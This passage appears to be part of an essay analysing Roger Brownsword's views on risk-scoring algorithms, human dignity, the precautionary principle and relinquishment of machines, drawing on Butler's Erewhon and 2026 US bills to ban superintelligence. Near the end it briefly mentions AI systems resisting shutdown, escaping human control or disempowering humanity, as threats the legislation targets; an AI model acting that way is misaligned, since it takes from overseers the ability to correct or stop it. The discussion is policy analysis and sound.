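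Doe can also object to the use of facts about other people. In the English case *CCN Systems Ltd v Data Protection Registrar* (1991), a tribunal considered credit decisions that drew on the records of unrelated people, such as a previous occupier of the applicant's house. It accepted that the information might help to predict who would repay, but held that using it was unfair to the individual. Brownsword thinks the same argument is stronger where someone's liberty is at stake. The argument can exclude an unrelated person's debts from Doe's file, but it can't exclude generalisation from other people, because every statistical prediction depends on it. Doe's own convictions raise his score only because people with similar convictions have often reoffended.

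Even facts about Doe himself, such as his sex or ethnic origin, may be unfair to use if he has no control over them. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used in bail and sentencing, uses more than a hundred factors to score defendants from 1 to 10, and treats a score of 5 or above as medium or high risk. Race is not one of the factors, but critics allege that the tool still discriminates against black defendants. As a group, black defendants have longer criminal histories and higher rates of reoffending, so they make up more of the people the tool wrongly rates as higher risk.

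Secrecy makes this harder to challenge. Brownsword borrows an example from Bert-Jaap Koops, where officials refuse a street food seller a licence to work in a security zone. If the reason is a drug conviction twenty years earlier, they can tell him so, and he can argue that it is too old to matter. If they relied on a score that comes from a complex combination of factors, there may be no such reason to give him. Koops suggests independent auditors for these cases. An auditor might find that a system is unfair in general, but the seller still wouldn't know what to say in his defence. Brownsword grants that full disclosure could help professional criminals avoid detection, so he leaves the balance to public debate.

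### Fewer mistakes, but more for some

A false positive is a person wrongly classed as a risk. Brownsword suggests that supporters of HD2a might accept technological management only if its false positive rate is no higher than that of rules and human judgment. However, a tool can pass this test and still treat one group worse than before, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 500 people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 200 in another group of the same size. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. Suppose also that human judges wrongly flag 20% of the non-reoffenders in each group.

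| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 | 1,300 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Tool's false positives | 150 (30%) | 60 (7.5%) | 210 (16%) |
| Judges' false positives | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 260 (20%) |

The tool wrongly flags 50 fewer people overall than the judges did, so it passes. But it wrongly flags 50 more people in the first group and 100 fewer in the second.

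This can happen even if nobody built prejudice into the tool. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, the tool's false-positive rate in this example is 0.3 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises with *p*. If an imperfect tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable in both, it must wrongly flag a larger share of the people who don't reoffend in the group with the higher reoffending rate. Defenders who call such a tool equally accurate for everyone and critics who call it biased can therefore both cite correct figures.

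Brownsword's threshold would be better if the tool had to meet it in each group separately. This tool would fail in the first group. The agency using it could require a higher score before flagging anyone, but would then miss more reoffenders. It could require a higher score for the first group alone, but two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their group. Equal treatment is part of HD2a, so its supporters could object to unequal error rates or to unequal score requirements. They have to decide which inequality is worse, and the idea of dignity doesn't obviously settle that.

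The threshold is also hard to apply outside an invented example. Officials learn of their mistake if they release a man who then commits a crime, but they usually never find out if they detain a man who would have done nothing. Brownsword asks whether machines can learn as well from false positives as from false negatives, the dangerous people they miss. They probably can't unless officials release some of the people the tool flags and see what happens, which few politicians would agree to. Andrea Roth, whom Brownsword quotes, observes that those who promote such tools in the name of accuracy typically want fewer false negatives.

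Brownsword leaves open whether a system that produces false positives could be acceptable. Detaining Doe reduces his agency, but releasing him might threaten someone else's life, and the commons' conditions include both agency and life. He provisionally gives existence priority over agency and leaves the matter for further work. That priority could justify a great deal of detention if regulators applied it to every small risk of death, so it needs a minimum likelihood of harm.

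### The EU's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

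The ban most directly answers the objection to judging character, because a profile alone can no longer mark someone as a future criminal. It also partly answers the objection to third-party data, since Doe's resemblance to other people cannot be the whole case against him. It helps with bias only where a biased profile would have been the sole basis for the prediction. By itself, the ban does not give Doe an explanation of his score or set a limit on false positives.

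Much depends on the word "solely". A tool like COMPAS might fall outside the ban because it counts a defendant's criminal history, which reflects what he has done. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it for the sentence. A judge who sees "high risk" on the file may find it hard not to rely on the score, and a defendant would find it hard to prove that the judge had done so.

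## Precaution or relinquishment: why he would keep the machines

Brownsword's remedies for unfair risk scores and over-reliance on assistants leave the machines in place. The Erewhonians destroyed theirs, and some of their reasons are better than the story's comic tone suggests.

### The case for destruction

In *Erewhon*, Butler attributes the case against the machines to an unnamed writer, whose "The Book of the Machines" admits that the machines of his own day are harmless. But he fears how fast they are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and contrasts this with how far machines have come in the last thousand. That a steam engine has little consciousness is no reassurance about its descendants, he argues, because a mollusc has little consciousness either. He wants people to check this progress while they still can, by destroying the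 most advanced machines in use.

To those who say machines will always be servants, he replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Engines already need many stokers, miners and coal merchants to fuel them. Anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind competitors who improve theirs, so people keep improving machines whether or not they want machines to rule. This argument is stronger than the one about consciousness, because it holds even if machines never want anything. It also anticipates Brownsword's worry about Diana, since in both cases people become dependent through steps that each look sensible.

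Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so the author thinks withdrawing it would bring anarchy, and that waiting would make the outcome worse. He would accept great suffering now to stop machines from superseding humanity later. But he concedes that if people lost every machine, tool and piece of clothing, along with the knowledge to make more, they would die out in six weeks. He therefore asks them to destroy only what they can do without.

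Butler had been less moderate in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 under the name Cellarius (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). The letter calls for "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Cellarius takes the objection as proof that our servitude has already begun, so no reply could count against him. The novel's six-week concession is more honest because it treats dependence on machines as a reason to keep some of them.

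In 1865 Butler answered his own letter in the same newspaper, and in the novel he attributes that answer to a rival author, who regards machines as extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, destroying the machines would be a kind of amputation. The comparison suits a spade better than Diana's assistant, because the assistant can suggest what its user should do. Even the rival author fears that machines will make the weak as capable as the strong, and that without the pressure of competition the human body will waste away.

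The Erewhonians sided with "The Book of the Machines", which called for destroying the inventions of the last 300 years, though its author would have preferred 500. They spent several years arguing over a type of mangle that washerwomen used, decided it was dangerous, and settled on 271 years, which was just enough to include it. The civil wars over the machines reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machinery fought with every modern weapon they had and invented new ones.

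Butler's narrator thinks the Erewhonians "cut their throats" over machinery. In the preface to the second edition, Butler called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that he had aimed them at another book, which he did not name. So it would be a mistake to read "The Book of the Machines" as what he proposed.

### A dishonourable future

Brownsword is right that dignity was "not explicitly part" of the Erewhonians' thinking, but something like it is clearly present. The author of "The Book of the Machines" imagines people who would happily let machines keep them as we keep horses and dogs. The machines would treat them kindly, and most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing for less money. He calls this future "dishonourable" and says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his remote ancestors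 had not been human. He feels the same about his descendants.

This is dignity as rank, the standing of human beings above animals and machines. It differs from foundational dignity (HD1) because the author does not complain that domesticated people would be unable to choose what is right. It is closer to duty-based dignity, under which people might owe it to themselves or their community not to accept such a life. The argument is weak. Plenty of Darwin's readers accepted that they had non-human ancestors and kept their self-respect, and Butler, who admired Darwin, knew this. The author can only tell anyone content with domestication that he has nothing in common with them.

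Brownsword could add that well-kept human pets, like the specimens in his imaginary zoo, would have lost their agency. "The Book of the Machines" could not easily give this answer, because it denies that people have free will. It argues that an engine driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but that other forces have fixed when he will want to. On this view, a man differs from a machine mostly in degree.

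HD1 requires free choice, so if nobody chooses freely, destroying the machines would not protect it. Many philosophers would answer that a choice is free if it comes from the person's own judgment, even when earlier causes determined that judgment. That answer would reconcile HD1 with determinism in general. But the Erewhonian writer uses determinism to deny the difference between the driver and the engine, and HD1 depends on that difference. An Erewhonian who accepts this argument could consistently destroy the machines to preserve humanity's rank, but not to preserve moral choice.

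### Better safe than sorry

Brownsword's own case for acting early starts from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which came from the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. At its weakest, the principle means that uncertainty alone cannot justify delay, and at its strongest, that states must take precautions. Brownsword applies it to all of the commons' conditions, including HD1. His argument has five steps.

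1. Some use of smart machines might damage one of the commons' conditions, perhaps irreversibly, although nobody is certain.
2. The benefits of that use depend on the commons' conditions and are not themselves among them.
3. If regulators act and the threat turns out to be unreal, the community loses some benefits.
4. If they do not act and the threat is real, the community loses one of the conditions on which all its benefits depend.
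5. So regulators should act.

Brownsword cites Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) for the objection that precaution ignores the losses it causes, above all the value of whatever regulators stop. Critics add that the community would bear these losses without knowing that the activity does any harm. Brownsword replies, using steps 3 and 4, that it makes no sense to protect a benefit by risking something everyone needs in order to enjoy it. This is convincing if the damage would be total, but less so if a condition would only become somewhat weaker. Principle 15 also covers only "cost-effective" measures, so its drafters were more concerned with cost than Brownsword's reading suggests.

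He does not extend this priority to lesser harms. If critics want to prohibit Facebook because it is addictive, regulators should weigh the harm a ban would prevent against the benefits people would lose. He takes the same view of a chatbot that a woman created from a dead friend's text messages to imitate the friend. People may find the chatbot disturbing, and supporters of the rights-based and duty-based views may disagree about it, but it does not threaten the commons.

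The weak point is step 2. Brownsword's list of what people need in order to exist includes whatever medical treatment is available. One of his examples of a life-saving application is a Google system that alerts doctors when patients are deteriorating. The system helps to provide a commons' condition, though it is not one itself. If regulators withdraw it because they fear that doctors will stop using their own judgment, some patients may die, so withdrawing the machine also carries a risk to the commons.

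Let *p* be the chance that keeping a machine damages the commons' conditions, and *q* the chance that giving it up does. If damage to the commons outweighs every ordinary benefit and *q* is zero, then any *p* above zero is reason enough to give the machine up. If *q* is also above zero, regulators cannot rely on "better safe than sorry", because both options carry a risk. They have to compare the two chances and how bad the damage would be in each case. This is the weighing that the critics asked for, except that lives and moral choice are now at stake on both sides.

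Brownsword could reply that people had medical care before the alert system existed, so doing without it leaves that condition unchanged. This is plausible for a machine that nobody relies on yet, but much less so if hospitals have since cut the staff who used to watch those patients. The Erewhonian author saw the same problem with steam, since a population that has grown around a machine suffers badly when it loses it. Precaution is therefore a better argument for holding back a new technology than for destroying an old one.

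Brownsword provisionally ranks existence above agency, which creates a difficulty for him. If existence also ranks above the conditions for moral choice, we would have to keep a machine that saved lives even if it somewhat weakened moral judgment. He does not say whether he accepts this. He also does not say how likely a threat must be before regulators act on it, beyond asking for a "plausible concern".

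### Why not destroy them?

Brownsword's principled objection to destroying the machines is that narrower measures are enough. Regulators can limit what assistants can do and protect people whom a system wrongly flags. Where the commons' conditions are safe, a community that respects the rule of law can settle its disagreements about dignity without endangering itself. He also thinks regulators should welcome technologies that improve the commons' conditions, and destroying the machines would eliminate these too.

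Brownsword's practical objection to destroying the machines is that hardly anyone would support it. Machine learning makes money in a global economy, armies and intelligence services want it, and there are "few votes" in restricting something that saves lives. This may well be true, but it shows only that destruction is unlikely. The writer of "The Book of the Machines" would have called the lack of support further evidence that people put their material interests first.

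In a footnote, Brownsword concedes that some people might think precaution "of Erewhonian proportions" is justified simply because someone could turn the technology to systematically malign ends. He does not answer this objection, and his own argument makes it difficult to dismiss, because malign use on that scale could threaten human existence and he has said that regulators should act on uncertain threats of that kind.

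The best answer available to Brownsword comes from Butler's story. Erewhon lost about half its people in getting rid of the machines, so *q* was enormous. Fiction is not evidence of what would happen in reality, but a government that shut down all the software running its hospitals, power grid and food supply would put many lives at risk. On Brownsword's own principle, precaution therefore counts against general destruction. But this answer does not apply to a ban on one dangerous kind of machine, especially one that nobody uses yet, because *q* could be very small.

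### Who would keep watch

Brownsword wants international agencies, new or existing, to monitor threats to the commons' conditions and take precautions. The national commissions would work with these agencies, raise alerts and organise the public debate behind each social licence. He compares the idea with Geoff Mulgan's 2016 proposal for a Machine Intelligence Commission in the UK.

Brownsword is not confident that any of this can work. He says suitable international agencies may be "an impossible dream", and he cites the rise and fall of the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, as a warning about national ones. He also leaves open who should sit on a commission, which matters because engineers and clergy would probably notice different threats to moral choice.

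Parts of the scheme now exist. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can report on risks but cannot issue orders. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, largely by agreement with the companies that make them. The European Union's AI Office can enforce rules, but only under EU law. None of these bodies is specifically tasked with finding out whether people are losing the habit of moral judgment, and none organises the public debate that could produce a social licence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives were urging the UN to act in September 2026, so even some of the industry's leaders seem to want more from it.

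### What others would give up

The modern debate about relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a dangerous technology, owes much to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems. In *Wired* in 2000, he worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. One accident or one malicious person could then cause damage that nobody could contain, possibly including human extinction. He proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international bans on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to verify for technologies that are mainly commercial.

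Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real but opposed giving up whole fields. He asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. Brownsword's step 2 faces the same difficulty. Kurzweil also thought a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. Max More's reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, adds that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". If More is right, a ban could itself damage the conditions for agency.

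Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers could agree not to build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or could design them to need a code from a secure central server for each copy. Brownsword's proposed limit on moral advice from assistants would similarly remove one function and keep the machine, but it would be harder to enforce.

Legislators have since proposed much broader limits. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would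 also pursue international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Sanders told him that people should not develop a superintelligence that could act independently of human control.

| Proposal | Main ground | What it would stop |
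|---|---|---|
| "The Book of the Machines" | Machines superseding humanity | Everything invented in the last 300 years |
| Joy | Extinction or uncontrollable damage | The most dangerous research in three fields |
| Kurzweil | The same dangers, weighed against benefits | Particular features, such as uncontrolled self-copying |
| Brownsword | Damage to the commons' conditions, including HD1 | Particular functions and uses |
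| Sanders and Casar | Loss of human control | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI until rules exist |

Another bill targets AI data centers. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote industry leaders' warnings, including predictions that AI will replace many or all jobs. Under Brownsword's scheme, job losses alone would call for proportionate caution unless they threatened people's means of living or their agency.

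Dignity differs from the other grounds because it can still apply when the machines work exactly as intended. If engineers proved that they could keep a superintelligence under control, Sanders's stated reason for the ban would lapse, but HD1 would still be at risk if everyone then let the machine decide what was right. HD1 offers little reason, however, to ban a superintelligence that only does physics. Brownsword would not need HD1 to take the bill seriously, since extinction and loss of control directly threaten the conditions for existence and agency. His practical objections to destruction are also weaker here, because superintelligence has not been built and no patients or businesses depend on it.

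This last point holds only if the ban is limited to future machines. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the agency might have to destroy systems that people rely on, and *q* would no longer be small. The second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to the threats to existence and agency that Brownsword thinks regulators must prevent, so his argument supports a ban on such systems better than a ban based on general ability.
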